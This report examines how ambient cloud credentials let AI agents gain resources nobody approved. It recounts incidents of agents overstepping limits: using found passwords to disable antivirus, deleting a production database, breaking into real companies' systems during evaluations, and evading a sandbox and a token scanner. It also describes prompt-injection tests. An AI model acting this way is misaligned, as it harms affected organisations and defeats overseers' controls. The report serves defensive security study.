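# Ambient cloud credentials as a route by which AI agents acquire unsanctioned resources

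## How cloud software gets its permissions

An ambient credential is a token or key that a program can obtain from its surroundings, without anyone handing it over for a particular purpose. Programs on rented machines in a cloud such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure commonly get their permissions this way. They query a service that responds only to requests from inside the machine, read a file, or pick up a value that an earlier program left for them. An AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, can do the same when it runs on such a machine. It may then gain unsanctioned resources, meaning computing power, data or lasting access that the responsible people never approved for its task. The agent does not need to break into anything, because the cloud supplies the credential to any program running in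 the right place.

### Proving who one is and being allowed to act

People and programs control cloud services by sending requests, such as to store a file, start a machine, or list records. For each request, the provider checks who sent it (authentication) and whether that sender is allowed to take the requested action (authorization).

An identity is the name under which the provider knows a sender, which can be a person or a piece of software. A credential, such as a password or a key, proves that identity. A token is a credential in the form of a piece of data, usually valid for a limited time. A permission lets an identity perform a certain action on a certain resource, such as reading the files in one storage folder. "Role" has two meanings. On AWS, a role is itself an identity with permissions, which a program can take on temporarily. On Google Cloud and in Kubernetes, a role is a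 named set of permissions that an administrator grants to an identity. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs containers (isolated packages of software) across many machines.

In Kubernetes, a program can pass the identity check and still have permission to do almost nothing. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, every namespace (a named partition of a cluster of machines) comes with a default software identity. Under the usual access rules, that identity can only discover what functions the cluster offers. The opposite case matters more for AI agents. Any program that presents a valid token for a powerful identity passes both the identity and permission checks, regardless of who wrote the program or what it was meant for.

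### Why clouds issue credentials on the spot

The older practice was to create a permanent key and copy it into a program's code or settings. A leaked copy worked until somebody noticed and cancelled it. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* explains that customers also had to get keys safely onto every machine, including those AWS starts automatically when demand rises, and update each machine whenever they changed the keys. AWS designed roles to remove this work. An administrator creates a role, defines who may use it and for which actions, and attaches it to a machine. Software on the machine then collects temporary credentials when it needs them. Microsoft's *Explore managed identities* gives the same motive for Azure's equivalent, saying that developers no longer need to manage any credentials.

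*Bound Service Account Tokens* (Kubernetes, 2019) describes three security faults in Kubernetes' early service account tokens. The tokens named no intended recipient, so anyone who received one could use it to pose as its sender elsewhere. They stayed valid for as long as the account existed. Kubernetes also stored them where many components could read them, which made each of those components at least as powerful as the account.

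The present arrangement is more secure than permanent keys. As a side effect, though, a program can act without a secret of its own, as long as it runs in the right place.

### Metadata services

A metadata service is a cloud service that gives a machine facts about itself, such as its name and network settings, and issues it short-lived credentials. An administrator attaches an identity to the machine, and a program running on the machine requests the credentials. The request needs little authorization. For example, someone querying from within a Google machine needs only the permissions for connecting to that machine, according to Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata*.

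The metadata service returns a credential that carries the permissions of the machine's identity, and those permissions are the same whichever program on the machine uses it. Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* warns that any process able to query the service can read all the values in it, including private keys that customers have put there, and tells customers to sandbox (wall off) any process that should not have that access. AWS allows only one role per machine at a time, but many machines can share a role, and a change to the role affects all of them.

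Developers often don't write the request themselves, because the standard AWS libraries and command-line tools fetch the credentials and use them automatically, as AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* describes. Google Cloud does the same, so that code can run unchanged on a developer's laptop and on a cloud machine. An agent that runs the provider's standard command-line tool therefore acts under the machine's identity, even if nobody considered this when installing the agent. The identity can also give access to other companies' services. For example, customers can arrange to access Anthropic's Claude models with a Google machine's identity token instead of a fixed key, as Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* explains.

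Such a credential lasts about an hour in examples from Google Cloud and Microsoft's *How to use managed identities for Azure resources on an Azure VM*. According to AWS, when a user takes on an AWS role, the credentials last an hour by default and up to 12 hours if the administrator chooses. That setting does not apply to roles assigned to machines. AWS rotates those credentials itself and makes the new set available at least five minutes before the old one expires.

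A one-hour lifetime limits how long a copied credential stays useful after it leaves the machine, but a program that stays on the machine can keep collecting new credentials as the old ones expire.

An AWS administrator who has permission to edit a role's policy can cancel the credentials that the role has already issued. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the cancellation affects every current user of the role, including legitimate ones, and covers credentials issued up to about 30 seconds afterwards. Credentials issued later work normally, so a program still on the machine regains access at the next rotation unless the administrator also detaches the role or cuts its permissions. Removing the role from the "instance profile" that links it to the machine can take up to an hour to take effect, so AWS recommends replacing the whole profile.

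Azure has comparable delays. Sumarigo-MSFT (2024), a Microsoft employee answering a customer's question, explained that the services behind managed identities keep a cache for around 24 hours, so a change to an identity's group or role can take several hours to take effect. Deleting the machine is a surer way to remove access if the identity is "system-assigned", because Azure deletes such an identity along with the resource it belongs to, according to cloud guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). A "user-assigned" identity exists independently and can serve many resources.

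### Service accounts in Kubernetes

A service account is an identity that belongs to software. AWS roles and Azure managed identities do much the same job. Google's metadata service issues tokens for Google's service accounts. Kubernetes has its own service accounts and delivers their credentials through a file.

An administrator creates a service account, grants it permissions and assigns it to a pod, the group of one or more containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit. If the administrator doesn't assign one, Kubernetes assigns the namespace's default account. Either way, Kubernetes places a token in the pod unless someone has turned this off. The token proves the account's identity to the API server, the program that handles all requests to control the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, any container in the pod can read the token if it mounts the volume that holds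 it.

A pod may also have a second identity, provided by the cloud platform its cluster runs on. If a customer attaches a Google service account to a whole cluster, every pod on that cluster can use it by default, according to Google Cloud's *Choose the best way to use and authenticate service accounts*. An administrator who checks only the Kubernetes permissions can miss this second identity.

The Kubernetes token nominally expires after an hour or when the pod disappears, whichever comes first, and software on each machine renews it before the hour is up. It can stay valid for longer because many programs had come to rely on tokens that never expired. To avoid breaking those programs, the designers had the server extend the new tokens to one year while reporting the shorter period to the program. In the design document, this extension is on by default, and administrators can turn it off.

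Nobody can revoke one of these short-lived tokens individually, because the cluster keeps no central list of the tokens it has issued. A Kubernetes administrator can instead delete the pod, which invalidates that pod's tokens, or delete and re-create the account, which invalidates all the account's tokens. However, an outside service that checks tokens without consulting the cluster will still accept a deleted pod's token until it expires.

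### Tokens inherited from a parent, a file or a setting

The oldest way for a program to get permissions is to inherit them from the program that started it, which involves no cloud service. The new program (the child process) receives, among other things, environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes along at the start, and sometimes files that its parent already holds open. *The Confused Deputy*, a UT Austin lecture, describes the two ways a process acquires an open file it did not open itself: by inheriting it or by having another process explicitly pass it. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, lists environment variables and mounted secrets (files that the platform makes available to a program) among the places where cloud agents find keys and tokens.

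Cloud software receives whatever credential a person or an earlier program put in place, perhaps for a quite different job, along with all of that credential's permissions. An agent that a developer starts from a working terminal can therefore have the developer's own cloud access from the start.

When a child process inherits a credential from its parent, the credential's lifetime does not depend on either process. A temporary token expires on its own schedule, and a permanent key keeps working after both processes have stopped. The parent can delete its own copy, but this does not affect the child's copy. Only whoever controls the account behind the credential can revoke it, and the method depends on the type of credential. AWS notes that revoking a role's temporary sessions does not affect requests signed with a user's long-term key.

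### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

All three sources let a program act with permissions that nobody chose for that particular action. Computer scientists worried about this long before cloud computing existed. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare wanted its compiler, a program that translates code, to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language. To let the compiler write its statistics file, the staff gave it permission to write any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. When the compiler tried to open that file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

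The compiler's code was correct when it was written, but Hardy argued that it became wrong when someone widened the compiler's permissions. The compiler then had two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory, and it had no way to specify which one to use for each file. Checking for the billing file by name would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and customers sometimes had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

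A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* applies the idea to AI agents, which can encounter misleading instructions in any email or document they read.

The broader term, ambient authority, comes from *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003), which defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if the person is worthy. File permissions in the Unix operating system work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under.

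A cloud token is formally like a key, since the program must present it with each request. In practice, the standard libraries fetch and attach the token automatically, so the program uses the authority without selecting it. A token for a role also ordinarily carries all of the role's permissions, so even a careful program that presents it deliberately is choosing an identity rather than the one permission the request needs.

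Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorizes its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply, and typing the file's name would accomplish nothing. In the UT Austin lecture's modern version, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler only that open file. This also serves least privilege, the rule that an identity should hold only the permissions its work requires.

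Critics had long held that nobody could revoke a capability after giving it away. Miller and colleagues answered that the giver can hand over a forwarding object in place of the resource, and later tell it to stop forwarding. The recipient, and anyone to whom the recipient passed the capability, still holds it but can no longer use it to reach the resource. Miller and colleagues did not claim that capabilities prevent all confusion, since a program that holds several and tries each in turn until one works can still use the wrong one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved formally that capability systems and ordinary access lists are fundamentally different.

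The harder objection for AI agents, a practical one, is that granting specific permissions one at a time requires someone to know which permission the agent will need next. As Hartman observes, an agent's needs change with every task. Granting a broad role avoids that work, and the compiler got its licence in the same way.

### An agent that summarizes logs

Suppose a company asks an agent to summarize last night's logs, the records its programs keep of their activity. The agent runs on a cloud machine whose role lets it read logs, read all of the company's storage and start new machines. Perhaps an earlier job on that machine needed all three permissions. Such a setup is ordinary. According to Google Cloud, its command-line tool can manage stored files and machines automatically if the service account has the right grants.

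| What the role allows | Does the task need it? | Excess authority |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Yes | None, if the permission covers only the logs in question |
| Read all storage | No | Access to every stored file, related to the logs or not |
| Start machines | No | Computing power at the company's expense |

Excess authority is the set of permissions an agent can use minus the set its task needs. Goel similarly says that risk arises when an agent's authority exceeds the minimum for the intended task and spreads through the tools it calls. Excess authority depends on the task as much as on the role. If the same machine had to back up all storage onto new machines, most of the excess would disappear, even though its permissions would stay the same.

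Now suppose the logs are very large, and the agent starts four more machines to get through them faster. The cloud checks the token, finds that the role may start machines, and starts them. Whether this use was sanctioned depends on whether the responsible people had approved extra machines for this task, which the cloud didn't check. If they had not, the machines are an unsanctioned resource, even though every permission check passed and the agent may only have been trying to finish the job.

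Excess authority and unsanctioned use can each occur without the other. An agent may have permission to read all storage and never open a file. An agent with no excess authority could read the logs its task requires and send a copy to an outsider, if its network connection allowed it. Use beyond the original task can also be sanctioned, as when a manager agrees to the four machines beforehand. Sometimes it is unclear what was sanctioned. An instruction to "use whatever you need" might cover one extra machine but probably not a thousand, and permission systems don't record where the limit lies. An investigator has to look at the instructions, the company's policies and what people reasonably understood by them.

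The same ambiguity appears in one of Google's security alerts. Google Cloud now flags attempts by an AI agent to fetch a service account token from the metadata service, and rates them low severity by default. Google advises looking for other findings from around the same time, which might indicate that the activity was malicious and not just a failure to follow good practice.

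## How an agent inherits more authority than its task needs

An operator's instruction passes through several programs before it takes effect in the cloud, and the last program determines which permissions apply. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for a gateway that checks agents' actions, describes the usual sequence. A user sends a message to the agent runtime, the program that operates the agent. The runtime forwards the conversation to a language model, which returns a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool and its inputs. The runtime then carries out the call on files, command lines or online services.

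The model just produces text, so only the process that carries out its tool calls needs a cloud identity. That process uses whichever identity its host machine provides. For the agent that summarizes logs, that identity is the machine's role, which has permission to read all storage and start machines.

### Where the task's limits drop out

An instruction to summarize last night's logs implies limits that any employee would understand. The model may well respect those limits, but the cloud can't enforce them because it never receives the instruction. When the model makes a tool call, the process attaches a token, and the cloud receives a request to read a certain file under the machine's role, with no description of the task.

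The user's own limits can stop applying at the same step. In aiAuthZ's design, the runtime authenticates with a service token that represents the runtime and never a user, so the gateway has to establish separately who is asking. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, a long-running resource acts under its own identity, and its creator's permissions do not determine what it can access. Goel describes how an employee who has no access to a code repository can ask a company-wide assistant to fetch the code, and the assistant's company credentials are enough to get it.

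A tool can also pass work to a program with more authority than the agent has. In Goel's example, an agent in a sandboxed container can trigger the company's deployment pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases new software. The pipeline runs with production credentials that the agent doesn't hold, but the agent can write a script and have the pipeline run it. Goel calls this privilege amplification. An administrator who checked only the container's permissions would miss it.

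Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that once an agent authenticates to an MCP server, it can use every tool on that server without a separate check for each. The tools share the server's permissions, so a tool meant for harmless requests may be able to carry out sensitive ones.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five points at which developers could restore limits: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool the agent chose, which file or recipient the tool call specifies, how much data comes back, and what authority a sub-agent receives. But agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Some newer systems try to infer the necessary permissions from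 the wording of each request, but that wording can be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

### A small test of a cloud agent

Goel's May 2026 paper models an agent as a language model, a set of tools, an execution environment and the authority available to it. The environment can supply credentials and network access, and can let the agent run commands and change files or settings that remain after the task.

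Goel assumes that agents are "benign but fallible". They follow their training and instructions, but can misread them, make errors or act on hostile text. Goel also assumes that the infrastructure works as designed and that attackers cannot tamper with it or the agent's code, and can only plant text where the agent will read it. Under these assumptions, any harm has to come through authority that somebody granted.

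The paper describes six classes of risk and tests four. It does not test the leaking of secrets through logs and error messages, or lasting changes to files or settings. Goel built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with tools to read and write files, run shell commands, send web requests and run a pipeline. The agent attempted each scenario ten times without a defence and ten times with a simple one, for a total of 80 runs. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond the intended scope of its task, for example by accessing a secret.

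| What the agent did in unsafe runs | Defence | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the shell when file tools were enough | A shorter list of permitted tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Followed instructions planted in a repository | Content filtering | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Accessed secrets in environment variables | Clearing secrets from the environment | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
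| Ran pipeline scripts that sent secrets out | Checking scripts against a policy | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The result for environment variables bears most directly on ambient credentials. Clearing the environment removes what the agent could misuse, so the rate was almost certain to fall to zero. The agent still completed its task in every run, and the defence added only about 23 seconds. Goel links the high rates for environment variables and pipeline scripts to agents running untrusted commands or scripts, so those rates are not evidence that GPT-5.1 looked for secrets on its own initiative.

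Content filtering did much worse, because planted instructions are hard to tell from legitimate material when they appear in text the agent needs for its work. It also added nearly 54 minutes because the agent kept retrying around the filtered content. With only ten runs on each side, even the improvement from nine unsafe runs to five could be due to chance.

The zeros are also less reassuring than they look, because an agent that behaved unsafely 26% of the time would still produce ten clean runs in a row about once in twenty attempts. Goel does not present the rates as estimates of how common these failures are, since the test used one model and four invented scenarios. In production, legitimate work often needs broader authority, and permissions are harder to remove without breaking something. There was a hint of this even in the test, where the shorter list of tools cut task completion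 from seven runs in ten to six.

### The default identity on Google's agent platform

In Goel's test the experimenter decided what the agent could reach, but on a commercial platform the provider's default settings may decide this. *Double Agents*, a 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine, a service on which customers deploy AI agents. By default the platform attached an identity called a service agent. A service agent is a service account, not an AI agent. Google creates and manages it so that one of its services can access a customer's resources.

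The researchers built an agent that would reveal the credentials it ran with, deployed it in a controlled environment, and then used those credentials themselves. In the customer's own project (Google Cloud's unit for grouping resources), the credentials let them list and read everything in every storage bucket. The credentials also worked in projects belonging to Google, where the researchers downloaded software images at the core of the agent platform that ordinary customer accounts could not open, and found other restricted images they had not known about. They could also read deployment files in the Google-managed project that hosted their agent.

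The credentials did not give access to a further restricted bucket mentioned in those deployment files. The token's "scopes", which limit the Google services it can be used with, included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not narrow them. The service agent had no permissions in those products by default, so it could not read data there. Unit 42 still considers the broad scopes a weakness, because they would not restrict the agent if it were later granted those permissions.

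The study shows that any code in the agent's position could have reached a great deal of data. Nothing in the published findings indicates that it also had permission to start machines. Because the researchers wrote the agent to expose its credentials, the study is not evidence of whether a model would choose to take them.

Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, had found that a human user with permission to update an AI agent could gain the permissions of the same service agent, which included reading stored chat sessions, the AI agents' memories and the contents of storage buckets. On a related Google service for large computing jobs, a user with view-only access could obtain another service agent's token and use it to read and write stored data. That service agent's role also allowed it to issue tokens for other accounts, but the stolen token's narrow scope blocked this. Google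 replied that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to consider whether a fix was necessary.

After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses and how. It recommended that customers replace the default with their own service account, with only the permissions their agent needs. Google confirmed that separate controls prevent the service agent from altering the production images, so a compromised agent could not use it to tamper with software that other customers run. Google also changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work.

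In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* still listed the service agent as the default identity for agents and noted that agents on the platform share service accounts. Google's guide to access control states that a service agent's permissions can include read access to all of a project's stored files and to its data in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service.

Google now recommends a separate identity for each agent. According to Google Cloud, the default roles let such an agent write logs, call models, and use its own sessions, memories and sandboxes. Customers select this option when they create the agent, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. Anyone who follows the recommendation starts with little excess authority and chooses what to add. A customer who accepts the default service agent instead may not realize there was a choice. "Working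 as intended" is a fair description of the service agent, but Google intended it to serve many different agents, most of which won't need to read every bucket.

### Shared credentials, leftover secrets and accumulated permissions

A credential shared by many workloads must cover all their needs. Suppose ten agents each need to read a different storage folder, and an administrator gives them one service account. The account needs access to all ten folders, so every agent can read nine that it doesn't need, even though the account as a whole may have no unnecessary permissions. Sharing also makes the logs less useful, since all ten agents appear under one name. OpenAI's evaluation agents shared a credential in the case that led to the July 2026 intrusion involving Hugging Face.

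Agents can also share an execution environment. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) reported a critical vulnerability in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building chatbots. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that all of a project's chatbots with custom code blocks effectively shared one execution environment. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reported that someone who compromised one chatbot could in some cases interfere with others in the same project. Giving each chatbot a narrower role would not have separated them, because their code ran in the same environment.

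Leftover secrets add authority that does not appear in the agent's role. For instance, an agent that can read a settings file can use a cloud key that a developer saved there months earlier. *SkillScope* (2026) describes a case involving a "skill", a package of instructions and code that an agent loads to do a certain kind of work. The skill collected local environment files containing secret keys, read traces of recent commands, and sent its report to an outside service, all of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Over-privilege, as the paper defines it, depends on the task, as excess authority does, so the same skill can be acceptable for another request.

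Temporary cloud credentials were meant to replace stored key files, and on cloud machines they often do. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) notes that the systems that issue them are poorly suited to developers' laptops. Many coding agents run on laptops that hold years of accumulated keys.

Hartman observes that an agent may also have too much authority even when each of its credentials follows least privilege, because the combination gives it more access than any single service account was meant to have. In Hartman's example, an agent reads performance figures from AWS, queries a database, opens tickets and sends chat messages to the engineers on call. Each permission is modest, and someone reviewing them one at a time would probably approve all four. Together they let the agent copy database records into a chat channel whose members have no access to the database. Goel classifies this as a composition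 risk, in which no single step is unsafe.

Gathering credentials in one place also makes that place worth attacking. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a program that companies use to route requests to AI models and that holds keys for many services. Hartman reports that the attackers collected cloud credentials, model keys and database passwords affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Humans carried out this attack, so it is evidence about the danger of concentrating credentials more than about agents. Hartman proposes replacing standing access with a credential broker that would issue a short-lived token for each action.

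Excess authority was common before agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privileges than they needed. It also suggests that the excess goes uncorrected because the holders never use most of it. A conventional program repeats the same few operations, so its spare permissions do no harm unless someone breaks in. An agent decides what to do as it works and may try something else when its first attempt fails, so permissions that were harmless when the old program held them can matter once an agent takes over the job.

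### Three causes of the same log entry

Suppose an agent that summarizes logs opens a payroll file, and the cloud's records show that the machine's role read the file at 3:12 a.m. An outsider may have planted an instruction in one of the logs to open the file. The agent may have opened it by mistake, perhaps because its name resembled a log's. Or the agent may have decided that payroll data would help it explain an error and write a better summary.

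All three would produce the same entry. With separate identities, an investigator could tell which agent was responsible. Google's platform records both the agent and the user when the agent acts on the user's behalf, but only the agent when it acts on its own authority. To learn why the agent opened the file, the investigator also needs the text the agent had read and the sequence of tool calls that followed.

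Injected instructions are the best documented of these causes, and *Agent Authenticator* lists an outsider who controls what an agent reads as the first of its adversaries. Agents can also use more powerful tools than a task needs without any injected instructions. In four of Goel's ten runs without a defence, the agent used the shell for work that simple file tools could do, although the scenario contained no planted instructions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports a similar pattern in larger tests, where 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios.

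When an agent uses a more powerful tool than its task needs, it is often hard to tell whether it did so by mistake or by choice. An agent that doesn't know which of its tools is more powerful cannot deliberately choose the weaker one. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labelling tools by privilege reduced premature use of the powerful ones, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. At least some of these selections therefore probably came from missing information rather than a settled preference for power.

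The reason an agent acquired unsanctioned resources matters for a threat model because it affects what happens next. An injected instruction serves an outsider and needs a channel to the agent, so defenders can look for the outsider and close the channel. An agent that starts a hundred machines by accident may run up a bill, but it has no reason to hide them or keep them running. When an agent itself chooses excessive means, defenders have no outsider to exclude. The agent may look for a way around any obstacle it meets, and other copies of the same model may make the same choice in similar circumstances.

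The evaluation organization METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Concerns about rogue deployment rest mainly on what agents choose for themselves. Many successful injections would be weak evidence that agents seek resources unprompted. Goel's results cannot settle whether they do either, because the threat model assumes that the agent is benign.

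The reason an agent makes a request matters much less for permissions. If the role cannot open the payroll file, the request fails whether an outsider, a misunderstanding or the agent's own plan prompted it. An administrator can remove excess authority without first deciding which of these to guard against.

The causes still matter when permissions are narrow, though. Narrow permissions offer no protection when the misuse needs only the authority that the task requires, as when the agent follows a planted instruction to put confidential details from the logs into its summary. They also work less well against an agent that keeps trying. A mistaken request usually ends with a refusal, but an agent determined to finish its task may go on to find the old key, which will still be in the settings file if the administrator narrowed only the role.

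## When agents use credentials they were not meant to use

Irregular's March 2026 report, *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, describes an agent that found an administrator's password in a file unrelated to its work and used it to switch off the antivirus software that was blocking its task. Nobody had told the agent to look for a password or interfere with the antivirus software. Over the following months, several AI developers disclosed similar behaviour in their own models.

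These cases show that agents sometimes use excess authority without an attacker directing them to. It is harder to tell why, because the instructions, the setup and the model all contributed, to different degrees in different cases.

### Irregular's simulated company

The company Irregular tests AI models' hacking abilities for leading laboratories. For these experiments, it built a fictional company with real servers and applications and gave agents routine jobs there. The agents ran on publicly available models. Their instructions never mentioned security but strongly emphasized success, and one agent's included the line "Do not take no for an answer!"

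In the first experiment, a lead agent passed research questions to an analyst agent, which had an ordinary user's login for the company's internal wiki. A user asked who the next chief executive would be, and the answer was in a document that only administrators could open. The analyst reported that it had no access. The lead agent kept demanding results and eventually ordered the analyst to exploit any vulnerability it could find. The analyst then found a secret key that developers had left in the wiki's source code, used it to pose as an administrator, and delivered the answer.

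The agent that found the password was running a backup server. An attacker who had got into the company's chat system asked it to download a file that was actually malware, and the antivirus software blocked the download. The agent first tried to turn the software off with its own permissions, which were too weak. It then searched the scripts in its tools folder, found the password, and used it to disable the protection and finish the download. The agent came up with this workaround itself, without the attacker suggesting it.

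In the third experiment, two agents wrote social media posts based on technical documents. A malicious user demanded that a post include the login details from one document and claimed that management had approved this. A filter blocked the post, but in some runs the agents then worked together to hide the password in the text so that the filter missed it.

Only the wiki experiment had no malicious user, so it is the strongest evidence of the three that agents use such credentials unprompted. Even there, the lead agent was instructed to have its analysts "creatively work around any obstacles", an instruction few managers would give a junior employee with a login and internet access.

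Irregular ran the experiments repeatedly but did not publish how often each outcome occurred. The agents seem to have usually refused when the user was malicious. They refused in most runs of the posting experiment, and the backup agent was very likely to give up once the antivirus software intervened.

Irregular suggests four contributing factors: freedom to run any command, instructions that encourage initiative, obstacles such as an "access denied" message, and pairs of agents that push each other to continue. These are sensible readings of the transcripts, but Irregular did not report varying the factors one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

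Irregular also states that the fictional company's agents operated under least privilege. That is true of the permissions the company assigned them, but the backup agent's tools folder contained a password.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their business. Its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that in April 2026 a coding agent used a leftover credential to delete the company's production database and its backups. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

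According to ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token*, an AI agent encountered mismatched credentials in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, using a token it had found that was unrelated to the task. The volume held the live data. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the deletion took nine seconds, and the newest remaining backup was three months old.

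Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove web domains. Heise online quotes Crane as saying that Railway gave no warning that the same token could delete production storage, and that PocketOS would never have kept it on file had anyone known. Railway has since changed its system to prevent a repeat. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS eventually got the data back. It also advises caution about the details, because some of them come from the chatbot's own account. A language model's explanation of its earlier actions may be plausible but inaccurate.

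### The Anthropic and Meta testing incidents

The most thoroughly studied cases come from cybersecurity tests. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides secret information on a target machine and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. A wider search later found a fourth case, which SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes in detail.

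Irregular had built all four exercises. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No prompt specified where Claude could or could not look for the flag. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

| Model | What led it outside the exercise | Credentials involved | Harm | Response to signs that the systems were real |
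|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had put its own target out of action and could not quit | A password stored on an outside system, which gave it administrator access | It took more credentials, changed account settings and read one person's personal information | It treated the systems as part of the exercise until its computing budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It had trouble reaching the target, and a real company shared the target's name | Application and infrastructure credentials taken from the company | It downloaded user data and deleted records | It recognized that the company was real and continued |
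| Claude Mythos 5 | It saw an opening in a document of setup instructions | Credentials from a security company's malware scanner | Its malicious software package ran on 15 real systems, and it entered the security company's database | It argued itself back into believing in a simulation |
| Internal research model | It could not reach the target, and scanned about 9,000 others | Credentials exposed on a company's web page | It compromised one company's application | It stopped |

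Most of these credentials were other people's secrets, on machines the agent had broken into or tricked, rather than ambient credentials. The incidents therefore show much more about what a model may do with a credential than about how easily a cloud grants permissions. Mythos 5 also came close to acquiring resources in the ordinary sense when it needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried to pay for one by using credentials for online payment services and by looking for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider.

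In July, Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model during a test). Claude had called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, and Anthropic accepted that Claude believed this. In a September reassessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way let it carry on, and to recklessness, meaning that it was ready to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

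The main evidence comes from resampling, in which researchers edit a transcript and restart the model from a chosen point. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the edits made a simulation less plausible, even though it admitted more often that real harm was possible. It stopped only when the researchers gave it unmistakable proof that the system was real. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown single outputs from the run without the preceding context, were also much more likely to recognize a real system. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack.

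The internal research model stopped its attack on its own, which made it look like the encouraging case, but it may have stopped by chance. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it continued the attack most of the time.

Anthropic also found that each model worked alone, stuck to its assigned exercise and did not try to hide what it had done. The misbehaviour therefore fell short of the more alarming threat models, which assume an agent that pursues something beyond its task, or at least keeps going after the task ends.

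Much less is public about Meta's case. On August 5, 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service during a test, after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access. The news site The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said that it had altered the victim's internal systems, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Irregular replied that Anthropic had already disclosed the same fault in the test environment, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Meta did not mention a credential in its statement. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a full retrospective would follow.

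### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes two serious episodes from that summer that an open internet connection cannot explain. Both involved an internal model built to work alone for very long periods.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then posted the work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record entries.

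In the other episode, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token in it. The model disguised the token and tried again, openly stating that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI does not say where the token came from or whether the model got the solutions.

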